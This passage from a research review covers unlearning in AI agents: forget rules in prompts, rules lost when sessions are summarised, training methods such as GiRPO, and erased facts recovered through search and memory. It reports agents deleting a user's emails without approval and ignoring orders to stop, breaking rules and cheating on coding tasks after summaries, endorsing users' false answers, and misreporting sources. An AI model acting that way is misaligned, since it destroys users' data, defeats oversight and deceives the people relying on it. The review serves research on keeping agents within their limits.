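| Source of the behaviour | Records in memory | Earlier training of the weights on AlfWorld |
| Forget target | An order of visiting certain items | The exact actions in one run of one task |
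| Author of the prompt | Trained conversion model | Fixed template containing the forbidden actions |
| Measure | Share of targets forgotten within five attempts | Share of runs that repeat every action |

Shi and Wang wrote their own version because no public code was available. It lacks the conversion model, which added 16 points for AlfWorld items in the ablation with GPT-4o-mini. Their agent is also a small model that had been trained with rewards for completing these household tasks, so the prompt had to counteract behavior learned in its weights. In the original study, the agent's experience was stored in its memory, and the owner had deleted it.

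Their measure, exact repetition, also affects the comparison, because an agent that adds one harmless step counts as having forgotten the trajectory. This makes forgetting look easier than it is, yet the method still did poorly. But the agent repeated some trajectories so rarely to begin with that there was little room to improve.

The test is therefore good evidence that a simple prompt does not reliably suppress behaviour a small model has learned in training. It is much weaker evidence that a prompt would fail with a large model that only needs to avoid a place after its records are deleted. Running the trained conversion model on the same 3,553 tasks, with both kinds of agent, would distinguish between the two explanations.

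A rule that exists only in a prompt has the further weakness that a later instruction can cancel it.

### Rules lost when a session is summarised

The rule can also disappear without anyone cancelling it. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches that limit, the program running the agent usually has a model summarise the session, then replaces the earlier text with the summary. Developers call this compaction. If the summary leaves out the rule, the agent continues without it.

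This may be what happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. Yue had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to an email inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue wrote that this had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. The agent started deleting emails, and Yue had to run to the host computer to stop it.

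According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Yue was not entirely sure why. Before the incident, she had removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files, but thought one might remain. Her screenshot also shows that the agent continued after several orders to stop, which the loss of the original instruction does not explain.

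The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the explanation to Yue, as does the press coverage, including Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026). None of these accounts adds technical evidence that compaction was responsible.

Experiments show that compaction can cause this kind of failure. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b. They asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. After about 100,000 tokens, the program summarised the session. A scripted message such as "continue" then prompted the agent to resume but did not authorise any deletions.

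In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before the summary, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. Only 25 of the summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary left the instruction out, compared with two of the 25 (8%) where the summary kept it.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern across seven models. Each agent received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, then did a long stretch of ordinary work before receiving a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while it was still in context. After a summary replaced the earlier context, agents broke it in 30% of runs. The rate ranged from 0% with GLM-5.1 to 59% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

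For five of the models, Chen had another model check whether each summary had kept the rule. Agents never broke a rule that the summary kept, but they broke 38% of the rules it left out. The summaries were deliberately short, so these figures are closer to a bad case than a typical one. Raising the summary limit from 15 words to 300 reduced violations from 28% to 7%.

### Which rules disappear

Summaries are more likely to drop restrictions on how an agent does its task than information it needs to finish the task. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined real coding sessions in which users had given 269 requirements before the first summary. The summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build and 37% of those about what not to do or touch.

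In another experiment, agents worked on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and nearly two after the tenth. Each new summary draws on the last one, so a lost rule does not come back. The instructions for writing summaries asked for constraints that should persist, but Claude Opus 4.6 still left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7.

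The agents that cheated began before the first summary, so this experiment does not show that losing the rules caused cheating. It does suggest that the losses are easy to miss because the agent keeps making progress. The agent can recover most of what a summary leaves out by rereading its own files, but it cannot recover the rules, which were written nowhere else.

A rule about forgetting is particularly likely to be broken after summarising, because it is a restriction and usually an arbitrary one to the model. In Chen's tests, summarising raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety rules, such as not revealing private data, by only 6. A model may refuse to reveal private data even without being told, but it would have no reason to leave cabinet 6 closed once the rule is gone.

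### Keeping the rule in place

When Chen stored the rule outside the conversation and reinserted it after every summary, violations fell to zero. The rule's original location also matters. In a test with three models, summarising caused no extra violations of rules in the system message, a block of instructions that the program keeps at the start of every prompt. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules in an ordinary user message and by 45 for rules in a memory entry.

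The prompts that Ye and colleagues generate would therefore be fairly safe in a system message that the program sends at every step, which is how Shi and Wang implemented them. An owner who types the rule into a long session has much less protection.

Anthropic similarly advises users of Claude Code, its coding agent, to put any rule that has to survive compaction in a file called CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder. After the incident, OpenClaw told Yue that it had written the need for approval into its memory as a hard rule. Chen's results suggest that such an entry helps only if the program reloads it after each summary.

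Users do not always know which of their instructions will matter later. Wang and colleagues tested a way to collect them automatically, in which a small model reads each user message and adds any standing instruction to a separate list, which the program attaches to every summary. The list kept 90–95% of the instructions, compared with 1–12% for the summaries alone. In multiple-choice tests of what the agent would do next, the share of answers that followed the instruction rose from about 54% to 93–96%.

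An agent may break a rule even after the rule is restored to the prompt. In the inbox experiment, the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after the summary, and the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 of 100 sessions. One of the summaries described the job as deleting promotional emails and spam, although the user had only asked for suggestions. After such a summary, the restored rule contradicts the agent's own description of its task.

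## Training the agent not to repeat a trajectory

A rule in a prompt works only while it is in the model's context and the model follows it. An owner who controls the model's weights can instead train the model until it stops taking the unwanted actions. Researchers first tried this on agents whose policy is a small neural network or a table of numbers rather than a language model.

### Making an agent worse in one environment

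*Reinforcement Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea that an agent has forgotten an environment when it does worse there. The definition is based on how people find things quickly in a place they know well and slowly in one they have forgotten. *Secure Forgetting*, a later paper by a team that included four of the same researchers, uses the same definition.

Their agent is a deep Q-network, the kind that Lipton and colleagues studied. In their first method, the agent wanders at random through the environment to be forgotten and records what happens. (A skilled agent would reach the goal too soon to see much.) The researchers then train it to minimise

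*L* = E₁[‖*Q*′(*s*)‖] + E₂[‖*Q*′(*s*) − *Q*(*s*)‖].

*Q* and *Q*′ are the agent's reward estimates before and after training, and ‖ ‖ takes the largest value across the actions. E₁ is an average over states in the target environment, and E₂ is an average over states elsewhere. The first term pushes the estimates in the target environment towards zero. Once they are all close to zero, the agent barely favours any action over another and moves almost at random. The second term keeps the agent's estimates elsewhere as they were.

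In the second method, the researchers add false obstacles to the environment, let the agent learn in the altered version, and adjust the obstacles according to what it learned. After several rounds, the agent's policy suits the altered layout and works badly in the real one.

In a grid world, the first method raised the average number of steps in the target grid from 19.3 to 55.8 and changed it little in the other grids. Ye and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could reconstruct the grid by watching the agent. A search program recovered 50% of the layout before unlearning and 20% afterwards.

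Retraining the agent from scratch without the target grid barely changed its performance on that grid. The agent had learned from the other grids to avoid obstacles and head for the goal, which was enough in a grid it had never seen. The researchers concluded that retraining fails to achieve forgetting. But the retrained agent is the reference for judging whether forgetting worked, so by that standard retraining succeeded and the agent that needed 55.8 steps failed.

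Making an agent worse on purpose can also be dangerous. In a simulated aircraft landing, the number of collisions tripled after unlearning.

### Removing trajectories and observations

Gong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *TrajDeleter*, applied the same idea to individual trajectories. Their agents learn from a fixed set of recordings, as a hospital might train an agent on past treatments instead of experimenting on patients. To remove some of the recordings, they train the policy *π* to maximise

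E_keep[*Q*(*s*, *π*(*s*))] − E_forget[*Q*(*s*, *π*(*s*))],

which is the expected reward in states from the trajectories to keep, minus the expected reward in states from those to forget. This made some agents unstable, so a second phase pulls the value estimates for the kept trajectories back towards the original ones.

To check this, the researchers trained several copies of the original agent a little further on all the data. They counted a trajectory as forgotten if the agent's value estimates along it after unlearning fell outside the range of the copies' estimates. On three simulated running robots, this audit still detected 7.4%, 0.5% and 9.5% of the target trajectories after unlearning, compared with 44–74% when the agent had only continued training on the remaining data. The audit detects only about 80% of the trajectories an agent trained on. Unlearning took about three minutes,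 while retraining took more than three hours.

This approach lowers the agent's performance in every state on the trajectory, however the agent got there. This is a problem when a trajectory worth keeping passes through the same states, as most routes through a kitchen do.

Yang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Selective Amnesia*, instead try to make the agent match one trained from scratch without a particular input. In a three-by-three grid, for example, the agent sees its position and whether it has collected a token, and the researchers remove the second input. Their method overwrites the values for "token collected" with those for "not collected" at the same position. It then works backwards along recorded trajectories, recalculates the value of each earlier step, and derives the best actions again.

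The resulting policy matched the retrained agent's completely in this grid. In CliffWalking, a larger grid with a cliff along one edge, the two agreed on 86% of actions on average. Unlike language models, these agents store their values in small tables, so it is possible to find and correct each affected number.

The same limitation applies to *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2026), which proves that an agent can delete a user's data exactly, as if that user had never interacted with the agent. After *T* runs, deletion takes on average a fraction *ρ*√(ln *T*) of the computation needed for retraining, where the designer chooses *ρ*. With a million runs and *ρ* = 0.01, this is about 4%. A smaller *ρ* reduces the computation for deletion but weakens the guarantee on how well the agent performs while it learns.

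### Why single actions are the wrong target

Shi and Wang wanted a method that removes a sequence of actions from an LLM agent but leaves each action available. Their poisoned trajectory completes an alarm-clock task and earns the full reward, so training reinforces every step, including the one involving the microwave.

The habit could also spread to other tasks. An agent that has picked up an egg and walked to a desk is in a situation similar to one in the poisoned run, so it may run the microwave there too.

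Methods for removing knowledge from language models usually work on pairs of prompts and responses. To apply them to agents, Shi and Wang split each trajectory into steps. Each prompt contains the history up to that step, and the response is the agent's next action. Training then makes each response less likely. But most of these actions, such as taking the clock from the dresser and going to the desk, are correct, so suppressing them one by one can leave the agent unable to do the task.

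### How group-based training scores attempts

The alternative builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that compares an agent's attempts at the same task. The agent tries a task several times and each attempt receives a reward. If *μ* is the average reward in the group and *σ* is the standard deviation, an attempt with reward *r* gets the score, or advantage,

*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*.

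Training makes actions from attempts with positive scores more likely and actions from attempts with negative scores less likely. Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 10, 10, 0 and 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 5, so the successes score +1 and the failures −1. If all four earn 10, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

Researchers had already used GRPO to remove concepts from a model's text. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) describes one such method, PURGE, which rewards an answer that contains none of the words associated with the concept. One could similarly penalise an agent whenever it repeats a forbidden trajectory. But the penalty would have an effect only when the agent repeated that trajectory during training, which is rare on some types of task.

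### Inserting the unwanted trajectory

The method that Shi and Wang propose, group-injected relative policy optimisation (GiRPO), adds the trajectory to the group every time.

1. The agent attempts the task several times, and each attempt receives its normal reward. The program discards any attempt that matches the forget target.
2. The program inserts the recorded forget target as though the agent had just produced it.
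3. It gives this trajectory a reward *r*ᶠ = min(*r*) − *δ*, where min(*r*) is the lowest reward among the real attempts and *δ* is a positive penalty. The trajectory therefore always ranks last, even if every real attempt fails.
4. It calculates *μ* and *σ* from the real attempts alone and uses them to score those attempts.
5. It scores the inserted trajectory against the same *μ* and *σ*, but never lets the score fall below a limit, −*λ*.

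In the paper's example, four real attempts each earn 10 and *δ* is 0.1, so the inserted trajectory gets 9.9.

| Scoring method | Each real attempt | Inserted trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with no inserted trajectory | 0 | – |
| GRPO with all five scored together | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| GiRPO | 0 | −0.1 |

If the program scores all five together, the average reward is 9.98 and the standard deviation is 0.04. Each real attempt then scores (10 − 9.98) / 0.04 = +0.5, and the inserted one scores (9.9 − 9.98) / 0.04 = −2. Reducing the penalty would not change these scores, because four equal rewards and one lower one always give +0.5 and −2, whether the gap is 0.1 or 5.

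The +0.5 is a problem because no real attempt was better than the others. If all four had failed, each would still get +0.5, and the agent would learn to repeat its failures. Shi and Wang prove that scoring everything together always adds a positive amount to the real attempts' scores. With four attempts, this amount is more than 0.2 whenever the standard deviation of their rewards is at most *δ*.

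Scoring the real attempts separately removes this distortion, but it creates another problem. Their standard deviation is zero, so the inserted trajectory's score would be −0.1 divided by zero. Programs usually add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid this. If that number is one millionth, the score is about −100,000, which would overwhelm everything else in the update. The limit prevents this. In the example *λ* is 0.1, so the score is −0.1. (It is a coincidence that the penalty is also 0.1.)

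The limit can largely determine the score. With *δ* and *λ* both set to 1, the inserted trajectories scored −0.995 on average. Without the limit, penalties of up to 10 gave similar results, but a penalty of 100 sharply reduced the agent's success rate.

GRPO also limits how much a single update can change an action's probability. GiRPO keeps this limit and, for tasks with nothing to forget, adds a penalty for drifting from the original model.

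GiRPO differs less from step-by-step methods than Shi and Wang suggest when they say that it suppresses the trajectory as a whole. Its update lowers the probability of each action given the history before it, as those methods do. But GiRPO also limits how strongly it pushes those probabilities down and, in the same update, rewards the agent for finding other ways to do the task.

### Results on cleaning tasks

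The main tests used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the same small model as in the test of prompts. One test used 650 tasks in which the agent cleans an object and puts it away, and the forget target for each task was one recorded trajectory. The agent then attempted each task five times.

Shi and Wang again measured exact repetition and added a second measure, judged similarity. GPT-4o-mini compares each new run with the recorded one and scores their similarity from 0% to 100%, based on whether the agent searched the same places, performed similar actions in a similar order and took a path of similar length. Even before unlearning, repetition was well below 100%, because the agent does not act the same way every time.

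| Method | Exact repetition | Judged similarity | Success on cleaning tasks | Success on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 33.9% | 83.0% | 91.5% | 87.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.2% | 13.4% | 0.9% | 76.6% |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 85.6% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 19.9% | 75.1% | 83.9% | 82.0% |
| GRPO on the other tasks only | 23.4% | 83.0% | 92.2% | 90.6% |
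| NPO and GRPO combined | 12.2% | 67.4% | 82.5% | 89.0% |
| GiRPO | 1.4% | 60.5% | 88.4% | 88.5% |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, making the recorded actions less likely without limit. It stopped the agent from repeating the trajectories, but only because the agent could no longer do the tasks. NPO is a gentler version of the same idea and had the same result. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer alternative trajectories, removed less than half of the repetitions. GiRPO almost eliminated them, and the success rate on cleaning tasks fell by only three percentage points.

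The comparison favors GiRPO somewhat more than it appears to. NPO did so badly partly because its training data contained no examples of other ways to do a cleaning task. When Shi and Wang added alternative trajectories for these tasks, NPO's success rate rose from 1.2% to 87.9%, although exact repetition was then 12% and success on cooling tasks fell by 20 points. GiRPO is also the only method in the table that rewards the agent for fresh attempts at the cleaning tasks. The GRPO agent was trained only on the other tasks, so the results do not show how much of GiRPO's advantage comes from inserting the trajectory and how much from extra practice on cleaning tasks.

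Exact repetition also changes easily, as the GRPO row shows. That agent had nothing to forget, but its repetitions fell by almost a third, while judged similarity stayed the same.

### Other household tasks and online shopping

GiRPO also reduced repetition on a mix of AlfWorld tasks and on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. The AlfWorld targets were 100 tasks drawn at random from all six types. The WebShop test used a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and targeted 100 of 1,000 tasks.

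| Target tasks | Exact repetition | Judged similarity | Success on target tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | 26.6% → 3.7% | 79.2% → 60.3% | 91.1% → 87.6% |
| Cooling | 19.7% → 3.6% | 76.4% → 61.7% | 83.7% → 86.5% |
| Mixed | 19.0% → 6.7% | 75.4% → 70.4% | 82.0% → 87.0% |
| WebShop | 19.4% → 3.9% | 86.5% → 79.5% | 68.1% → 76.2% |

Success on the remaining tasks stayed level or improved slightly in every case except heating, where it fell by half a point. On WebShop, gradient ascent reduced repetition to 6.2%, but success on the target tasks fell to 54.5%.

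GiRPO removed the smallest share of repetitions in the mixed test, possibly because the agent kept practising hundreds of similar tasks that it was supposed to remember. A request to forget a few particular runs is probably more like the mixed test than like the removal of a whole type of task.

### Successful trajectories are harder to remove

Of the 650 cleaning trajectories, 595 had completed the task and 55 had failed. After GiRPO, the agent still repeated an average of nine of the successful ones each time it went through the tasks. It repeated none of the failed ones in five attempts at each.

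Shi and Wang conclude that successful trajectories are much harder to remove because training has embedded them more deeply in the policy. This is plausible, but the agent repeated successful trajectories in only nine of 595 attempts, or 1.5%. At that rate, the 275 attempts at tasks with a failed trajectory would produce about four repetitions, so finding none is weak evidence of a difference at best. Shi and Wang also do not report how often the agent repeated the failed trajectories before unlearning, and if it rarely did, there was little to remove.

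They also report that the success rate fell from 100% to 93% on tasks whose forgotten trajectory had succeeded, and rose from 0% to 40% on tasks where it had failed. The starting rates are 100% and 0% because they sorted the tasks by the outcome of one recorded run. In a second run, the untreated agent would presumably also have failed some tasks in the first group and completed some in the second, so part of both changes is ordinary variation between runs.

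If successful trajectories are harder to remove, this matters for most requests to forget. For example, the household robot's route to the medicine cabinet was a successful trajectory.

### What exact matching misses

After GiRPO, judged similarity on the cleaning tasks was still 60.5%. Some similarity is unavoidable, since any successful run has to find the object, clean it and put it away. But a trajectory can also pass the exact-match test with a trivial change.

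Shi and Wang show two runs of an ordinary alarm-clock task, one from before unlearning and one from after. In the shorter run, the agent goes to the dresser, takes the clock, goes to the desk and puts it down. In the longer run, it first goes to a drawer, opens it and finds it empty, then does the same four things.

A difference like this would not be enough for a poisoned trajectory, because an agent that opened a drawer and then ran the microwave as before would count as having forgotten. The experiments used ordinary household and shopping runs, so they do not test whether GiRPO removes a harmful action or stops it from spreading to other tasks. A better measure for poisoned trajectories would be how often the agent runs the microwave when the task doesn't call for it.

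Neither exact repetition nor judged similarity shows whether an intruder could still infer the robot owner's medical condition from a new route.

Besides access to the weights, GiRPO requires the owner to keep a copy of the trajectory until training ends and, as with the conversion model, to let the agent attempt the same tasks again.

### Whether the behaviour returns

None of the GiRPO experiments continues training the agent afterwards. Shi and Wang leave to future work whether fine-tuning or clever prompts could bring a trajectory back.

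Earlier research on reinforcement learning does not settle the question either. Ye and colleagues note that an agent can relearn a forgotten environment by treating it as a new one, but they present this as a convenience for owners who change their minds. Gong and colleagues had agents learn and unlearn the same trajectories up to ten times. The agents' overall performance stayed within 4% of the original, but the researchers did not measure whether relearning became faster.

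The closest test used chat models. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) studied two models that could answer a question correctly but often endorsed a user's wrong answer when told to please the user. They trained the models to answer as if that instruction were absent, then trained them further in different ways. The table shows how often the models endorsed false claims on questions outside the training data.

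| Stage | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 71.1% | 63.1% |
| After unlearning | 1.1% | 4.9% |
| After 100 further steps on honest answers | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| After 10 further steps on the old deceptive examples | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| After 10 further steps on new deceptive examples | 78.8% | 80.6% |

Ordinary training barely changed the result, but ten training steps on examples of the old behaviour restored most or all of it. The same kind of training had less effect on the original models, which gave in on only 44% and 31% of the questions where they had not done so before. Unlearning therefore seems to have suppressed the behaviour but left much of it in the weights.

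Tang and Khanna made the behaviour harder to restore by simulating such retraining during unlearning. Ten steps of retraining on the old examples then brought it back to only 4% and 11%. But 25 steps overcame this protection in QwQ-32B, and the models made less use of legitimate context in their prompts.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on a separate, benign dataset can lead it to recover text it had unlearned.

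These results are about answers and text, so they may not carry over to sequences of actions. But an agent can easily produce the wrong kind of training examples by itself. After GiRPO, it still repeats about nine of the cleaning trajectories on each pass through the tasks, and they usually succeed. If the owner later trains the agent on its successful runs, the successful repeats will be among them. A record of the old run in a memory file could have a similar effect without any training, because agents tend to copy the examples they retrieve.

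Researchers could test this by continuing ordinary reward training after GiRPO and counting exact repetitions at regular intervals. They would also need a comparison agent that had never trained on those trajectories, which might find the same efficient run by itself. If the treated agent returned to the old trajectories sooner than the comparison agent reached them, some trace of them must have survived in its weights.

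## Recovery of erased information through search and other tools

An erased fact can also return without further training, because a language model can use information in its prompt whether or not it learned that information in training. Search results, database entries, documents and user messages all reach the model through the prompt.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, gave this problem its name. By "ununlearning" they mean using the prompt to give a model knowledge that it has lost or never had. If *M* is the original model, *M*′ the unlearned one and *q* a question about the erased knowledge, then with a suitable prompt

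*M*(*q*) ≈ *M*′(*prompt* + *q*).

In one example, a developer wants a model that cannot reason about tigers. The model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. Even if the developer perfectly erases the model's knowledge of tigers, the model still knows about cats, size and stripes, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and then ask about it. To prevent this, the developer would have to erase stripes as well, and the model could no longer describe a zebra.

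Even perfect unlearning would not help, because a model that never trained on tigers would understand the user's definition just as well. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs.

Their paper has no experiments, and it covers only knowledge that a developer considers impermissible, not private data. A model can't work out a door code from general knowledge, so someone has to supply the code or the agent has to find it. But later tests support the paper's central claim. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on text with one area of biology filtered out, and the models still did well on questions about that area when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

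Whether recovering erased information counts as a failure depends on who supplied it. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) treats recovery as something users need. For example, after a company removes a user's personal records from a model, the user may paste in one of those records and ask a question about it.

Peng and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, and all six made models worse at using the erased facts when the prompt contained them. The worst results came from methods such as RMU, which disrupts the model's internal processing of the erased material. After RMU, Qwen3-8B scored 0.05 out of 1 on questions whose answers were in the prompt. The researchers then added a term to the training objective that keeps the model's answers close to the original model's whenever the prompt contains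 the fact. This raised the score to 0.97, while the score without the fact in the prompt rose only from 0.00 to 0.01.

An unlearned model may therefore fail to use a search result even when the result contains the answer.

### What an unlearned model recovers with tools

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, measured how much unlearned information an agent can recover by looking it up. They made three open Qwen models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, unlearn facts about 100 famous people from the RWKU benchmark and facts from the Harry Potter books from the MUSE benchmark. They then put each model into an agent with web search, Wikipedia search, a page reader and local databases about the same people and books.

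The table shows how much of the erased answers each version reproduced, on a scale of 0 to 100. The unlearning method is negative preference optimisation (NPO). The last column shows the effect of a second training stage.

| Model and target | Original, no tools | Original, tools | Unlearned, no tools | Unlearned, tools | After second stage, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, people | 57.7 | 74.6 | 44.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |
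| Qwen2.5-7B, people | 49.3 | 67.6 | 35.1 | 61.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, people | 58.2 | 86.7 | 28.3 | 86.0 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, books | 37.9 | 43.3 | 9.7 | 29.8 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 17.7 | 34.9 | 10.0 | 32.9 | 22.4 |

With tools, the unlearned models reached 91–99% of the original models' scores on famous people, and 69% and 94% on the books. Three other unlearning methods tested on Qwen3-4B had the same weakness, and tools raised their scores by 15 to 25 points.

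The increase comes from the tools, not the agent software around the model. When the researchers kept the software but disabled the tools, the unlearned Qwen3-4B scored 45.8, almost the same as the model alone.

Some of the recovered information may have come from the models' weights rather than the search results. Unlearning had left a good deal in the weights, especially in Qwen3-4B, which still scored 44.6 on famous people without tools. When asked where "King", a writer of horror and suspense, was born, the unlearned model alone answered with Robert Louis Stevenson's birthplace. With a search tool, it correctly gave Stephen King's birthplace, but wrote that the search had found no specific result and that it was relying on "general knowledge". A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, but the search may have prompted it to recall information still in its weights.

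### Training an agent not to seek the fact

Chen and colleagues' remedy, agentic tool unlearning, is for developers who release a model and cannot control which tools other people connect to it. The researchers are concerned with information that the model must not disclose at all, even with a source, such as passages from a copyrighted book, so they do not regard every lookup as a failure.

The first stage is ordinary unlearning of the weights. The second stage trains the model as an agent.

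1. The program gives the model search tools and asks it about the forget target. It also asks about related facts that the model should keep and sets general tasks with harmless tools, such as a calendar and an order lookup.
2. The model attempts each question four times. For questions about the target, the program tries to include at least two attempts that end in a safe answer, such as "I do not know", and at least two that use no tools.
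3. A second language model reads each whole attempt, including the searches and their results, and gives it a reward.
4. GRPO, the group-based method that GiRPO also builds on, compares the four rewards and adjusts the weights. A penalty keeps the model close to its state after the first stage.

For questions about the forget target, the rewards are as follows.

| What the agent did | Reward |
|---|---|
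| Refused or gave an uninformative answer | +1.0 |
| Gave an ambiguous answer with no clear leak | +0.3 |
| Searched for the target but did not expose the answer | −0.5 |
| Brought up information about the target during the attempt | −1.0 |
| Revealed the answer at the end | −2.0 |

If the four attempts earn +1.0, +0.3, −0.5 and −2.0, GRPO scores them at about +1.16, +0.54, −0.18 and −1.52. The agent therefore learns both to withhold the answer and to search less for the target. On questions about facts it should keep, a correct answer earns +1.0 and an unnecessary refusal earns −1.0, which discourages the agent from refusing everything.

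The second stage removed most of what tools had added. For Qwen3-4B, the score on famous people fell from 68.6 to 47.5, which is 2.4 points above the same trained agent's score without tools. The second stage also lowered the score, from 64.0 to 46.7, when the researchers replaced several search tools with similar ones that the model had not trained on.

The agent still used tools on 64% of questions about the target, down from 77%, so much of the change lay in what it searched for and how it used the results. In one example, it looked for a book's author in a film database, named the wrong author and claimed that "external knowledge" confirmed the answer. In another, it completed the phrase "King of ___" with "abilia". The reward table has no separate penalty for false answers, and the model that assigns the rewards may classify a made-up name as safe.

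The agent could still use tools fairly well for legitimate tasks. On 40 tasks with tools that were new to it, it got 88% right, compared with 93% before the second stage and 80% for the original model. The drop during the second stage was only two tasks. Its score on facts about related people fell from 60.6 to 55.8, but with Qwen3-8B the same score rose from 80.7 to 85.7.

A user can still recover more of the erased information by telling the agent to search before answering. This instruction raised the trained Qwen3-4B agent's score from 47.5 to 59.6, and it raised the score of the agent without the second stage to 89.9.

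Results also depend on the model that gives the rewards. The researchers chose Qwen2.5-7B, whose rewards exactly matched those of human annotators in 64% of cases. With the newer Qwen3-8B in that role, agreement was 42% and the trained agent scored 60.0 on the forget target.

### AUBench and a definition of agent unlearning

AUBench, the benchmark that Lin and colleagues built, tests weights, memory and tools separately and together. It comes with a definition of agent unlearning based on the worst case. Let *A* be the agent before unlearning and *A*′ the agent afterwards. The two conditions are

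*Rec*(*A*′) ≤ *ε* and *U*(*A*) − *U*(*A*′) ≤ *η*.

*Rec* is the highest expected recovery of the erased knowledge over all the routes and ways of asking that the test allows. *U* is the agent's performance on everything it should keep, and *ε* and *η* are limits the evaluator sets. An agent that never reveals a fact when answering from its weights still fails if it reveals the fact after a search. The evaluator must also state which sources the agent can reach, because no agent could meet the first condition for a fact that any source might contain.

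The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on TOFU's 200 invented authors, then made them unlearn ten using NPO, gradient difference (GD) or KL minimisation (KL). GD and KL both train against the erased answers while trying to preserve the rest. The agent used Mem0 as its memory and had a search tool that covered a fixed collection of 800 local pages.

Each cell in the table gives the F1 score on erased facts, then the F1 score on retained facts. F1 measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer, as a percentage.

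| Model and method | Alone | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 49.8 / 50.2 | – | – | – |
| Llama, GD | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 16.4 / 24.8 | 18.8 / 26.1 |
| Llama, KL | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 16.9 / 24.8 | 19.1 / 28.5 |
| Llama, NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 14.5 / 15.2 | 15.8 / 23.3 |
| Qwen, original | 43.6 / 43.4 | – | – | – |
| Qwen, GD | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
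| Qwen, KL | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| Qwen, NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

Memory raised the score on erased facts in five of the six cases. For Qwen after KL, adding both memory and search raised the score from 16.8 to 36.9. Of the three Qwen versions, this one seemed to have forgotten the most on its own, but it recovered the most as an agent. If the limit *ε* were 25%, it would pass without memory and tools but fail with them.

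Search contributed almost nothing to that increase, because this agent called the search tool on only 0.5% of the questions about erased facts. Memory alone had already raised the score to 30.1. The tool's description in the prompt may have changed how the agent answered, since its score on retained facts also rose.

It is unclear whether the agent recovered erased facts from memory. Lin and colleagues describe building the benchmark's profiles from all 200 authors, but they state in one caption that the memory and the pages hold no record of the erased authors. On average, memory raised the score by 22 points for retained facts and only 4 for erased ones, which fits the caption. But in one example, the agent with memory correctly mentioned that an erased author's mother was a zoologist, a detail the model had left out when it answered alone.

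If the records were missing, memories about other authors may have helped the agent phrase its answers more like the reference answers. An answer can score fairly well on phrasing alone. In the same example, the model's answer without memory contained none of the key facts about the author's parents but scored 22.5%.

### Why lower scores with search do not show forgetting

Search alone lowered the score on erased facts in all six cases, but it also lowered the scores on retained facts by about as much on average. This is weak evidence that a search tool helps an agent forget, because search that worked properly should have improved the answers about retained facts.

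After GD, Qwen gave empty answers to 58% of questions about erased facts and 53% of questions about retained ones. After KL, 24.5% of its answers about erased facts were empty. These can account for the whole drop in its score after KL, from 16.8% without search to 14.9% with it. Empty answers score zero, so the others must have averaged about 20% (14.9 ÷ 0.755), slightly more than the score without search.

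Llama gave no empty answers with search alone. After GD or KL, it called the tool on at least 96% of questions and still answered badly. Lin and colleagues suggest that the altered weights conflicted with the search results. Unlearned models also have difficulty with facts in their prompts, which could contribute. But KL had barely changed Llama, whose score on retained facts went from 50.2 to 50.4 after unlearning, then fell to 24.8 with search. This suggests a general problem with how the model used the tool. Running the original models with search would have settled the question, but the researchers did not do so.

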